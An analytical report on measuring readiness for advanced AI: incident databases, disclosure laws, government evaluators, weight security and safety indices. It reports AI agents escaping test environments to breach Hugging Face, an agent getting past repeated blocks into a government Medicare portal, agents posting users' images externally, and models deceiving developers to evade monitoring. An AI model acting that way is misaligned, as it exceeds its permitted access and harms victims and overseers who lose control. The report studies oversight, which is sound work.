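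The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (AIM) is almost entirely automatic. *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a daily search of a service that processes more than 150,000 news articles a day. Language models sort the AI-related events into incidents, hazards and unrelated news. An incident has led to harm, such as injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a violation of rights or damage to property, while a hazard could plausibly lead to such harm. The models then classify each article separately, and the event gets the label that most of its articles received. For example, if two of three articles about an "incident" describe only a hazard, the label changes to hazard. The OECD does not independently verify the articles.

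MIT AI Risk Initiative's *How is AI harming us?* explains that the MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify 1,600 incidents from AIID by cause, type of risk and severity. The tracker collects no incidents of its own, so adding its total to AIID's would count the same events twice.

| | AIID | OECD monitor | MIT tracker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of entries | Submissions and editors' research, mostly news | News articles | AIID |
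| What counts | Alleged harm or near harm | Actual harm, or plausible future harm | Whatever AIID has accepted |
| Checking | Human editors | Language models | Language model, with spot checks |
| Duplicates | Editors put all reports of an event in one record | Software groups similar events | Same grouping as AIID |
| Size | Numbering has passed 1,700 | About 19,500 (December 2026) | 1,600 |
| Recent trend | 148 records added in May to July 2026, up from 109 in the previous three months | About 28 new entries a day in November 2026 | Incidents with moderate or severe harm of several kinds almost doubled from 2023 to 2024 |

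The OECD's *AIM* is more than ten times the size of AIID, partly because it includes hazards, a category that covers warnings and forecasts. Of 17 AIM entries dated 1 December 2026, six were hazards. One was a former OpenAI researcher's prediction that AI could cause a collapse in asset prices, and another was a credit-rating agency's stress test. A count of failures should exclude hazards. The entries classed as incidents also include a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated network.

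The monitor's total also changes for reasons unrelated to AI. It was about 17,629 when the newest entry in the OECD list was from 14 September 2026, but about 17,048 when the newest entry was from 16 September. The OECD is reclassifying its older entries by its current method, which may explain the drop. The total was 18,935 when the newest entry was from 10 November.

AIID's growth depends heavily on what its editors choose to research. Atherton (2026) reports in *AI Incident Roundup* that the database added 148 records from May to July 2026, 36% more than the 109 in the roundup for February to April. The two roundups before that, which start in August 2025, cover 101 and 108 records. But Atherton, one of the database's editors, had looked into AI-generated election videos in Kosovo and then worked backwards through local news there, and at least 15 of the 148 records concern Kosovo. Without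 those 15, the increase is 22%. Some of the remaining records describe events from as long ago as 2020.

The longer-term increase is large enough to remain after this kind of correction. Globaia, which keeps a timeline of AI failures, cites Stanford's *AI Index 2026* as reporting fewer than 100 AIID incidents a year until 2022 and 362 in 2025. Booth (2026) wrote in TIME that reports rose by 50% a year from 2022 to 2024. These figures are good evidence that more incidents were reported, but they don't show whether AI systems became more dangerous to use.

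Most of these incidents also have little to do with readiness for transformative AI. Atherton sorted the 148 records into categories, the largest of which is scams and impersonation, with 27. Agents, cybersecurity and operational misuse account for 11. Two of the scams used fake pictures of missing dogs to get money from the owners, and a simple count gives each of these scams the same weight as the attack on Hugging Face.

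### One breach on three lists

The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's experimental models in July 2026 shows how much the lists differ. The AI Incident Database (AIID) has a single record of it, *Incident 1604* (2026), which combines 12 reports, including three statements by the two companies. According to the record, the editor inferred the incident's date, 11 July, from Hugging Face's account, and some of the agents' attempted actions were never confirmed as successful.

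The OECD monitor has at least seven entries that wholly or partly concern the same attack. The first, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), appeared on 20 July, before anyone had publicly connected the agent to OpenAI. OECD's *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) appeared on 25 July and dates the attack to 11 to 13 July. OECD's *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) appeared on 26 July and dates it to 22 July, the day after OpenAI took responsibility.

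Two entries from 28 July differ on the number of victims. OECD's *OpenAI Rogue AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face and Modal Labs Customer* (2026) mentions one other victim, while OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026) mentions four other platforms. On 31 July, OECD's *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) reported breaches at both companies but said that no agents had left OpenAI's network, which is hard to reconcile with the breaches. The last of the seven entries, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Autonomously Coordinate and Execute Cyberattacks on Hugging Face* (2026), reported on 6 August that the agents had been coordinating for months.

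The monitor's design makes such repetition likely. It adds articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that the software will probably treat later coverage as a separate event. A big story that unfolds over weeks therefore produces more entries than a small one that the press drops after a day, so the count is most inflated for the most important events. The count may be useful as a rough measure of public attention, but the seven entries don't represent seven separate breaches.

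The MIT tracker takes over AIID's grouping, so the attack can appear there only once, with grades for severity and cause added.

Human editors also have to decide what counts as one incident. AIID has a single record for OpenAI agents that reportedly posted ChatGPT users' images to outside websites in 53 instances. A single record makes sense if the same fault caused all 53, but a researcher who wants to know how often the fault occurred needs the larger number.

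### What the law requires companies to report

All three lists depend on somebody making an event public. Reporting laws are meant to reach events that companies would rather keep to themselves.

California's SB 53 requires frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. As enacted in 2025, the law covers four kinds of event:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or injury
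- harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour.

Under this definition, the Hugging Face attack could fall outside the law. OpenAI lost control of its models, but nobody was physically hurt. The fourth category might have applied, but a lawyer could dispute both whether the models had deceived OpenAI itself and whether they had shown a materially higher risk of catastrophe. A threshold of death or injury is much too high for an indicator of readiness, because it leaves out near misses.

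The EU's AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and its code of practice sets deadlines for companies that sign it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has the shortest standard deadline of the three.

| Rules | Deadline | Who receives the report | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|
| California (SB 53) | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; in the urgent cases, an appropriate authority such as the police | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 |
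| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | No regular public list |
| New York (RAISE Act) | 72 hours after the company determines that an incident has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | A yearly report by the office |

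The public can read the news-based lists but not the reports that companies have to file. California exempts individual reports from its public records law. Its first summary might say, for example, that developers had reported six incidents, without identifying the companies or the models. That would show that developers were using the reporting system, but other developers could learn little from it unless officials also shared the technical details. According to Ziosi and colleagues, California still has to decide how to triage incident reports.

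Booth notes that both SB 53 and the EU's law cover only the most serious incidents. Volunteers and journalists will therefore remain the main source of information about other incidents.

The US government has so far relied on pressure. About two weeks after the White House accord, its AI task force warned companies that it would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force adopted its charter on 15 October 2026, which gives it until about 12 February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. The task force discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting.

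Such a system could improve the government's readiness a good deal without producing anything the public can read. In October 2025, Metaculus forecasters gave even odds that the government will have a public list in 2030, and a system with no public output would not count toward that.

### How long disclosure took in 2026

The incidents that companies disclosed in 2026 are a test of how well reporting works. For each one, an outsider would want to know when it happened, when the developer noticed, when the developer told the victim or the authorities, and when the public found out.

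The Hugging Face attack became public quickly, mainly because the victim disclosed it. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) appeared on 16 July, five days after the date in AIID. The company had detected the intrusion itself and analysed it largely with its own AI. OpenAI publicly attributed the attack to its models on 21 July. According to the OECD monitor, OpenAI had failed to notice the breach for days. *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026) contrasts Hugging Face's detailed account with OpenAI's short list.

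A breach of an Australian government website took much longer to come out. The AI Incident Database's *Government of Australia* dates it to 18 June 2026. An OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicines got past repeated blocks, entered non-public parts of a Medicare statistics portal and wrote files to an internal server. Officials knew of no access to personal Medicare information. Information Age reported that the government was not told until September, so the delay was 75 to 104 days. The government has since announced an AI safety regulator that will make rapid incident reporting compulsory.

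It is unclear how much of that delay passed before OpenAI noticed the breach. If it noticed in late August, its monitoring was poor but its notification was fairly quick, whereas the reverse is true if it noticed in June. The reporting deadlines in California and New York don't limit how long detection takes, because they run only from when the company discovers an incident or determines that one has occurred. A company that rarely searches its logs could take months to find a breach and still report it on time.

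By 16 October 2026, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune. If a case from those months was first published on that date, it appeared 15 to 24 weeks after it happened.

The 19 cases OpenAI published are a lot for a company to admit to, but they may be a small part of the total. California's lawsuit alleges more than 80 losses of control. If all 19 cases are among those, OpenAI had published less than a quarter of them. The comparison is rough, because the two figures may cover different periods and some losses of control may have been too trivial to publish, but it is one of the few clues to how much goes unreported.

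Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which a Claude model broke into a real outside system during a cybersecurity test. The models had been told that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The disclosures alone do not show how quickly Anthropic reacted, because that requires a date for each intrusion and its discovery.

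These disclosures are a mixed sign for readiness, because the companies lost control of their models but then told the public. A scorer who deducts points for each disclosed incident would rank a company that hides everything above both OpenAI and Anthropic. It makes more sense to score disclosure and loss of control separately, and to deduct points for long delays.

### Why the count can rise while AI gets safer

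The number of incidents on a list is the product of three things:

reported incidents = exposure × true rate × share reported

An incident list can grow even as each use of AI becomes less risky, because its length depends on exposure (how much people use AI), the true rate (how many incidents occur per unit of use) and the share reported (the fraction of incidents that reach the list). Suppose use rises from 100 to 300 units, the true rate falls from 2 incidents per unit to 1, and the share reported rises from 10% to 40%. The first year's list has 100 × 2 × 0.1 = 20 incidents and the later year's has 300 × 1 × 0.4 = 120, six times as many, even though the true rate has halved.

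Total harm has still risen, from 200 incidents to 300, because use has tripled. The lower rate is an improvement for someone deciding whether to use an AI agent, but a hospital or a computer emergency team has to cope with the higher total.

A list can also shrink while the true rate of incidents rises. If companies became more secretive and the share of incidents they reported fell from 40% to 5%, the true rate could quadruple, from 1 to 4, and the list would still shrink from 120 incidents to 60 at the same level of use.

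Estimating the true incident rate requires knowing the share of incidents that get reported, as well as the exposure. For example, 120 reports over 300 units of use is 0.4 reported incidents per unit. If somewhere between 10% and 40% of incidents are reported, the true rate could be between 1 and 4 per unit.

One can sometimes estimate the share of incidents a list misses by comparing it with a second list, as ecologists do when they catch, mark and recatch animals. If one list has 60 incidents, another has 50 and 30 are on both, the first list includes 60% of the incidents on the second. If the lists are independent, the first probably includes about 60% of all incidents, which suggests a total of 100. AIID and the OECD monitor are poorly suited to this method because both depend on the news, so the overlap would be too large and the estimated total too low. A regulator could get a better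 estimate by comparing companies' reports with those from victims.

### Making the numbers more useful

Usage data would be the most direct improvement. The OECD already offers a partial substitute by comparing incidents with all news about AI. The monitor's developers found that the number of incidents was rising while their share of AI news events was stable in OECD data. According to the monitor's own page, the share has fallen. The comparison is a useful check on the alarming totals, but news coverage is a poor measure of exposure. A month full of product launches would lower the share even if the number of incidents stayed the same. The OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) tracks how coverage shifts between 14 themes, but coverage of a theme can also decline because editors lose interest in it.

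The right unit of use depends on the type of incident. It could be miles driven for robotaxis, or hours run with access to tools, including inside the company, for agents that escape from tests. Developers have these figures and could report them in confidence to a regulator, which could publish the incident rate.

Severity grades would stop fake pictures of lost dogs from counting as much as a cyberattack. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* uses such grades to pick out incidents that did moderate or severe harm of several kinds. But severity is hard to grade consistently. In a trial described in the initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two experts independently rated ten incidents on ten types of harm. Their agreement on severity was 0.31, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. Several language models agreed with the experts'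 final, negotiated ratings at least as well as the experts had agreed with each other. This makes automatic grading practical, though 0.31 is a low standard to match and the trial covered only ten incidents.

For readiness, a second grade for potential harm would matter more than the grade for actual harm. The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so a grade based only on actual harm would rank it below many traffic accidents. Assessing potential harm takes even more judgement, and the grader needs to know what the system did and what stopped it. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) therefore recommends that developers keep information such as activity logs for investigators, and it specifies what incident reports should contain.

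The same reasoning favours collecting near misses. Kolt and colleagues say developers should also report harms "that did not materialize". The hazards the OECD lists are a poor substitute, because they include forecasts of job losses as well as events in which a safeguard almost failed. Near misses are also the events outsiders are least likely to see, since there may be no victim to complain.

Reporting delays distort the most recent part of any trend. The Medicare breach happened in June, but it is number 1707 in AIID, and the batch of records up to the end of July stopped at 1618, so anyone counting June's incidents from that batch would have missed it. Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025) warns that AIID's figures for past years keep changing. Lists should sort incidents by event date and mark recent months as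 incomplete. Anyone comparing two years should allow the same time for late reports in both.

Public incident lists don't help if people are afraid to report. Kolt and colleagues suggest sharing safety information only with developers that contribute their own, which would give developers a reason to report. Under their proposal, only governments would receive commercially sensitive details about training, while information about incidents and safeguards would also go to other developers and independent experts. This could spread lessons quickly among companies, but the public would depend on what those experts chose to pass on.

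Aviation protects individuals who report safety problems. Since 1976, pilots, controllers and mechanics in the US have been able to send confidential reports of mistakes and close calls to NASA instead of their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). NASA removes the names and publishes many of the reports in a searchable database. The FAA generally waives penalties for unintentional violations if the person filed a report within ten days. These protections don't cover accidents or crimes.

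A similar channel for AI could have been useful before the Hugging Face attack. According to a New York Times article in the AI Incident Database's record, two OpenAI employees had told top executives months earlier that they were worried about the company's newest models, and the executives ignored them. With a protected channel, they could have told someone outside the company without risking their jobs. The protection should cover the employee more than the employer, because a company that could escape penalties by reporting would have less reason to prevent the next breach.

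NASA cautions that even aviation's confidential reports, which are voluntary, cannot be used to infer how common a problem is. US accident rates come from a separate system, in which operators must report accidents to investigators and the government estimates how many hours aircraft fly.

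## Indicators of society's preparedness

Society's preparedness includes whether a government could investigate AI accidents as thoroughly as plane crashes, and whether hospitals and computer networks could withstand an attack that got past a developer's safeguards. Frameworks, audits and incident lists measure little of this. Researchers and officials have proposed other indicators, but few are well developed, and many of the available figures are only amounts of money.

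### Government evaluators

The obvious indicators are the budget, staff, access to models and legal powers of the government bodies that test AI. The think tank IFP argues that readiness requires such capacity because competing companies keep secret much of what they know about their models. Its example is the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which were much better than earlier models at carrying out large cyberattacks on their own. The White House hurriedly set up a task force, and weeks later the agency that defends America's critical infrastructure still had no access to Mythos.

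The main US evaluator is the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It began as the US AI Safety Institute and was until recently called CAISI. Its British counterpart is the AI Security Institute (AISI).

| | CAISSI (US) | AISI (UK) |
|---|---|---|
| Annual budget | $10 million, or about $15 million in 2026 with a loan | Roughly $80 million to $90 million |
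| Staff | Less than a third of AISI's | More than 100 technical staff, plus others |
| Access to models | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Published results | Stopped publishing its model assessments in June 2026 | Still publishes |
| Own power to block a release | None | None |

The British budget in the table is inferred from two comparisons. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) puts CAISI's $10 million at about an eighth of AISI's budget. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* includes the loan and finds that AISI has almost six times as much, which is consistent with the first comparison. AISI will get an extra £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026), whereas a bill that a House committee advanced in June would raise the American budget only to $20 million.

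A budget is easier to interpret when compared with the cost of the work it has to fund. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration's AI Action Plan asks of it, so a budget of $15 million would cover about 18%. IFP puts the cost of a minimal version at $26 million, close to the $27 million the administration requested for 2027. IFP wants a bigger centre, and its estimates depend on assumptions about salaries and staffing, but it publishes those assumptions so others can check them.

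Money does not guarantee stability or influence either. The White House removed one CAISI director in April 2026 after four days in the job, and Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that his successor resigned in July after three months. The head of CAISI's parent institute has since also served as its acting director. ABC News reports that officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear this could lead the centre to soften its findings to suit the industry, while others think it could bring the centre more prominence and funding.

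A better measure might be how many flaws an evaluator finds that the developer didn't know about. Transformer notes that OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by the American centre. However, companies choose what to put in these reports and may leave out findings that a government considers sensitive.

AISI's access to unreleased models can change quickly because developers grant it voluntarily. In June 2026, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI had been one of a handful of organisations with access to Mythos and Fable before their release. By September, Anthropic had reportedly left AISI out of its pre-release tests for the first time, withholding Mythos 5.1 (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). The White House wanted American officials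 to review new models from OpenAI and Anthropic before the British tested them (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). In October, Britain's AI minister said that AISI would keep its pre-release access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

A yes-or-no indicator of access could therefore have changed twice in a few months. The share of a year's frontier models that AISI tested before release would be more stable and would reveal any gaps.

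Even an evaluator with plenty of money and access is limited by the available science. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports that AISI found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems. The finding appears in a letter that Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, cited in November.

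### Whether a government can stop a release

This power is arguably worth counting because a government may find a danger that the developer disputes or has commercial reasons to ignore. In 2026 the US government acted on such a concern, but only after the model's release.

On 12 June, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The Miami Herald's *The White House asks Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 days after release* reports that the order arrived by letter at 5:21 p.m. and that one of the models was unavailable within hours. Anthropic disabled both models for every customer, although the order covered only foreign nationals. The law firm Greenberg Traurig calls this the first known American use of export controls for this purpose.

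The government was worried that users might be able to bypass the safeguards limiting Fable 5's use for certain cybersecurity tasks. Anthropic described the problem as narrow and said it had received no detailed written support for the government's position. The company restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the order, according to *Fable’s Return and Fallout*.

The Future of Life Institute reports that similar restrictions later applied to OpenAI's latest Sol model. Transformer reports that the administration delayed GPT-5.6 and then approved it, which seems to be the same episode.

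The US government can now stop a model, but readiness also depends on what triggers that power, who decides and what evidence they use. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Fable 5 days before it went offline, but its findings had little influence on the decision, which emerged from a struggle among the president's advisers, cabinet members and business leaders. The government has not published the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes, so outsiders cannot tell whether the suspension was justified or what Anthropic had to do to end it.

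Export controls are also poorly suited to preventing misuse. If Anthropic could have verified its customers' nationality, it could presumably have kept serving Americans, including any who wanted to misuse the model. Khan describes an Anthropic proposal for a system like aviation's, which would tie the government's power to a known standard by letting it block or reverse the deployment of models that fail its tests.

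Britain has less power over American developers. Its AI minister told companies in October that they should "not release the system" if they could not control the risks, but AISI cannot enforce that advice.

### Protection of model weights

A government achieves little by blocking a model's release if thieves already have the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo and colleagues, 2024), from the research organisation RAND, defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker a company could probably keep out. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and level 2 should stop professionals making opportunistic attempts. Level 3 should stop crime syndicates and insiders, level 4 the routine operations of the leading state hacking groups, and level 5 the top-priority operations of the most capable ones.

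These levels are more useful than a count of security measures because they specify what the measures must achieve. A company with excellent encryption and a careless administrator could complete most of a checklist and still be at a low level.

Outsiders can see whether a company has named a target security level, what security practices it describes and whether anyone has reported a theft. They can't confirm that the defences work, so the low scores for weight security in the White House study mostly reflected what companies disclosed. The absence of known thefts is also weak evidence of security, because copying a file leaves the original in place and the company may never notice.

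An auditor could publish the security level a company has reached without revealing how its defences work. Before that, expert attackers could test the defences by trying to steal a harmless file protected in the same way as the model weights. But fully testing level 5 requires the resources of a major intelligence agency.

### Protection of whistleblowers

Whistleblowers can reveal problems that a company has hidden from both auditors and the public. The Future of Life Institute assesses whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated people who spoke up. These are three of the four indicators in its grade for governance and accountability. In July 2026, Anthropic got the best grade, a B, and four of the nine companies failed.

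The first two indicators are fairly easy to check if the company publishes its policy. The third is harder to check, but Meta's case shows why it matters. The institute found the quality of Meta's policy reasonable but criticised the company for actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, a contract that forbids the person who signs it from criticising the company. Outsiders can learn about such a contract from a lawsuit or a former employee, but they can't count the people who kept quiet because of one. The institute also relies partly on a survey of companies, which only five of the nine answered.

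California's SB 53 should provide another figure, the number of whistleblowers' reports. The law protects certain employees who report catastrophic risks, requires large developers to have an anonymous internal reporting channel, and requires the state's attorney general to publish an anonymised summary of whistleblowers' reports each year from 2027. A low number could mean that companies are behaving well or that employees are afraid to report. It would also exclude warnings that never left the company, such as the ones that two OpenAI employees reportedly gave executives before the Hugging Face attack.

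### Resilience to attacks and accidents

Resilience matters because safeguards won't stop every dangerous model, and governments can't recall a model whose weights are freely available. Britain has published several relevant measures.

The measure so far of preparedness for emergencies involving AI agents is whether planning has started. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) describes work on how to respond to such incidents, which could spread faster and more widely than the emergencies governments usually plan for. A written plan would be progress, but an exercise would be better evidence of preparedness because it could reveal, for example, that the person who is supposed to disconnect a system doesn't have the authority to do it.

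The speed of reporting is easier to measure. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) describes a British bill that would require operators of essential services such as energy and water to report serious cyberattacks within 24 hours. As with the reporting laws for developers, measuring compliance would also require knowing when the operator noticed the attack.

The case for measuring how fast organisations fix software flaws has become much stronger. The Future of Life Institute reports that Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws and, in the cheapest cases, wrote working attacks for under $50 a run. If an attacker's AI can exploit a flaw one day after finding it and the defender takes 14 days to install a fix, the system is exposed for 13 days. Halving the repair time would cut the exposure to six days.

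The Cabinet Office reports that two pilot projects using AI helped find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. This is encouraging, but we don't know from this figure how long the repairs took or how many flaws remain. A thousand repairs would be much more impressive if the pilots had found 1,100 flaws than if they had found 10,000. The severity of the flaws also matters, because the pilots could have fixed a thousand trivial ones and missed one that could shut down a hospital.

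Measuring the speed of repairs has a precedent. In 2021, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency ordered federal agencies to fix most newer security flaws within two weeks after it added them to its list of flaws that attackers were known to be using. The share of repairs that met this deadline would be a good indicator, except that two weeks may now be too long and the list deliberately excludes flaws that nobody has been seen exploiting.

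The number of AI-assisted cyberattacks is another possible indicator. Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that there had been more such attacks that month than in the previous six months combined. This is a worrying sign, but the comparison depends on investigators recognising AI's role. In the recent attack on Britain's work and pensions ministry, for example, the government inferred AI's involvement from the attack's speed and nature while it was still investigating.

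The newest British figures on preparedness for biological misuse are about spending. In October, the Treasury announced £165 million for biosecurity, with £100 million for a laboratory that will use AI to detect biological threats and £65 million for surveillance and medical countermeasures. Better detection would also help against natural epidemics, so this spending could be worthwhile even if AI never helps anyone build a weapon. These figures don't measure how quickly Britain could detect an unfamiliar pathogen or produce a treatment.

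Screening of synthetic DNA orders has a more direct measure. The International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an industry group, has estimated that its members, which agree to screen orders and customers, account for about 80% of the world's commercial gene synthesis capacity. However, a criminal needs only one supplier that doesn't screen. The figure also doesn't measure how many dangerous orders the members catch, which researchers could test by placing disguised orders.

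### Cooperation between companies and countries

Companies that share safety research can fix a problem once instead of each discovering it separately, and early warnings can stop the same attack from succeeding twice. A count of joint projects would be less sensitive to one uncooperative newcomer than the Metaculus question about collaboration between labs. But it would give a shared blog post the same weight as a year of joint experiments unless someone graded the projects.

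The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on 9 November 2026, includes a promise to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that six countries and ten companies signed, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

The number of signatories is a poor indicator because adding ten small countries would raise it more than adding China, though China has far more influence over frontier AI. The signatories also set no deadlines for warning one another, so one that waited a month might still keep its promise. More informative indicators would be the number of alerts, the hours each took to arrive and the number of recipients who changed something as a result. Confidential alerts, however, would be as hard for the public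 to count as confidential incident reports.

Treaties could bind countries that might otherwise race each other, but their value as an indicator depends on whether they limit how powerful a model may be, whether inspectors can check compliance and whether the leading AI countries have joined. A simple count of AI treaties would therefore be misleading. For example, the Council of Europe's AI convention, opened for signature in 2024, is binding, but it concerns human rights, democracy and the rule of law and sets no such limit. Forecasters see almost no chance of a global mechanism for sharing AI's benefits before 2030.

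Burnham hopes the G20 will agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. His proposed principles include human control, openness about risks and independent checks on developers. These are broad enough that countries could sign up to them without changing much, so a scorer should wait for the text before counting the compact as a limit on AI.

### Why AI readiness rankings answer another question

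Two well-known rankings might seem to offer a shortcut. The International Monetary Fund's AI Preparedness Index, published in 2024, covers 174 economies and has four components:

- digital infrastructure
- human capital and labour market policies
- innovation and economic integration
- regulation and ethics.

Even the last of these mostly measures whether a country's laws suit digital business and whether its government can enforce them. The IMF is assessing which countries are able to gain from AI and help workers adapt.

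The 2024 edition of Oxford Insights' Government AI Readiness Index has three pillars: government, the technology sector, and data and infrastructure. The government pillar includes a national vision for AI, governance and ethics, digital capacity, and adaptability. The other two pillars include the technology sector's maturity and capacity for innovation, people's skills, and the availability and representativeness of data.

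The United States came third in the IMF's index, behind Singapore and Denmark, and first in the 2024 edition of Oxford Insights' index. These rankings are reasonable given the indices' purpose, since the country has the leading AI companies, plenty of computing power and many skilled workers. But in 2026 its AI evaluator had no permanent head and less than a fifth of the money IFP thought it needed, and its cyber defence agency waited weeks for access to a model that could attack the systems the agency protects.

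The two kinds of readiness overlap. A government with skilled technical staff and modern computers will find it easier to test models and repair its software, so a very low rank in either index is a warning sign. A high rank is much less informative. For example, raising CAISSI's budget from $15 million to $84 million could greatly improve America's ability to spot a dangerous model, but neither index measures that ability.

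## Combining indicators and comparing them over time

The Future of Life Institute combines many indicators of AI companies' safety practices into one grade per company. It has published this AI Safety Index four times since December 2024. The grades are reasonable evidence of which companies are ahead but much weaker evidence of whether companies are improving, because the institute has changed the indicators, companies and reviewers for each new edition.

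### How the AI Safety Index works

The July 2026 edition covers nine companies and has 37 indicators in six domains.

| Domain | Indicators | Example | Best grade | Companies with an F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | 6 | Outside testing before release | C+ | 4 |
| Current harms | 9 | Results on safety benchmarks | B- | 2 |
| Safety frameworks | 4 | Measurable risk thresholds | B- | 2 |
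| Existential safety | 4 | A strategy for controlling AGI | D+ | 6 |
| Governance and accountability | 4 | Quality of the whistleblowing policy | B | 4 |
| Information sharing | 10 | Publishing the instructions given to a chatbot | B+ | 0 |

The institute's staff gathered public evidence up to 3 June 2026, so the grades don't reflect the attack on Hugging Face that July. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey, mostly about things companies seldom publish, such as how they use their models internally. Seven outside experts then read the evidence and graded the companies in the domains they knew best. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator.

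The institute converts the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F, and averages the reviewers' grades in each domain. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores. If reviewers weighted the indicators within a domain equally, each existential safety indicator would make up about 4% of the overall score, and each information sharing indicator less than 2%.

Anthropic came first in July 2026 with 2.66, followed by OpenAI with 2.28, Google DeepMind with 2.01 and Meta with 1.32. The other five companies scored below 1. Existential safety, the domain most closely related to readiness for transformative AI, was also the weakest. It covers companies' strategies for controlling very advanced AI, their monitoring of their own models and their safety research. The reviewers found that even the top three had "no explicit safety strategy" and scored higher than the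 rest only because of their research and support for outside researchers. Anthropic's overall C+ is therefore generous as a measure of readiness, because its B+ for information sharing helps offset a D+ in existential safety.

Small differences between scores mean very little. OpenAI's grade fell from C+ to C in July 2026 because its score dropped by 0.03, from 2.31 to 2.28. If four reviewers grade one of the six domains and one of them raises a company's grade by a full letter, the overall score rises by 1 / (4 × 6), or about 0.04. The institute gives OpenAI a C in its table of results and a C+ in the text.

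### Four editions

The Future of Life Institute published the first edition as *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024) and the next two as *AI Safety Index Summer 2025* (2025) and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). The table shows the changes in method alongside the scores. Z.ai appears as Zhipu AI in the first two editions.

| | Dec 2024 | July 2025 | Dec 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indicators | 42 | 33 | 35 | 37 |
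| Companies | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
| Reviewers | 7 | 6 | 8 | 7 |
| Companies that answered the survey | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
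| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 |
| Average of all companies | 1.25 | 1.40 | 1.56 | 1.27 |
| Average of the original six | 1.25 | 1.57 | 1.74 | 1.63 |

The average score for all companies fell by 0.28 between December 2025 and July 2026, partly because the institute added Mistral, the lowest scorer. Without Mistral, the July average would have been 1.39 instead of 1.27. Dropping a low-scoring company can likewise raise the average without any company improving. The institute chooses companies mainly by how capable their models are, but it kept DeepSeek for one more edition even though the company had no model in the top ten. Dropping DeepSeek would have raised the July average to about 1.38.

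Following the same six companies avoids this problem. Their average rose by about half a point in the first year and then fell by 0.11 points. But a fixed sample does not correct for changes in the indicators or the reviewers.

### Which changes reflect conduct

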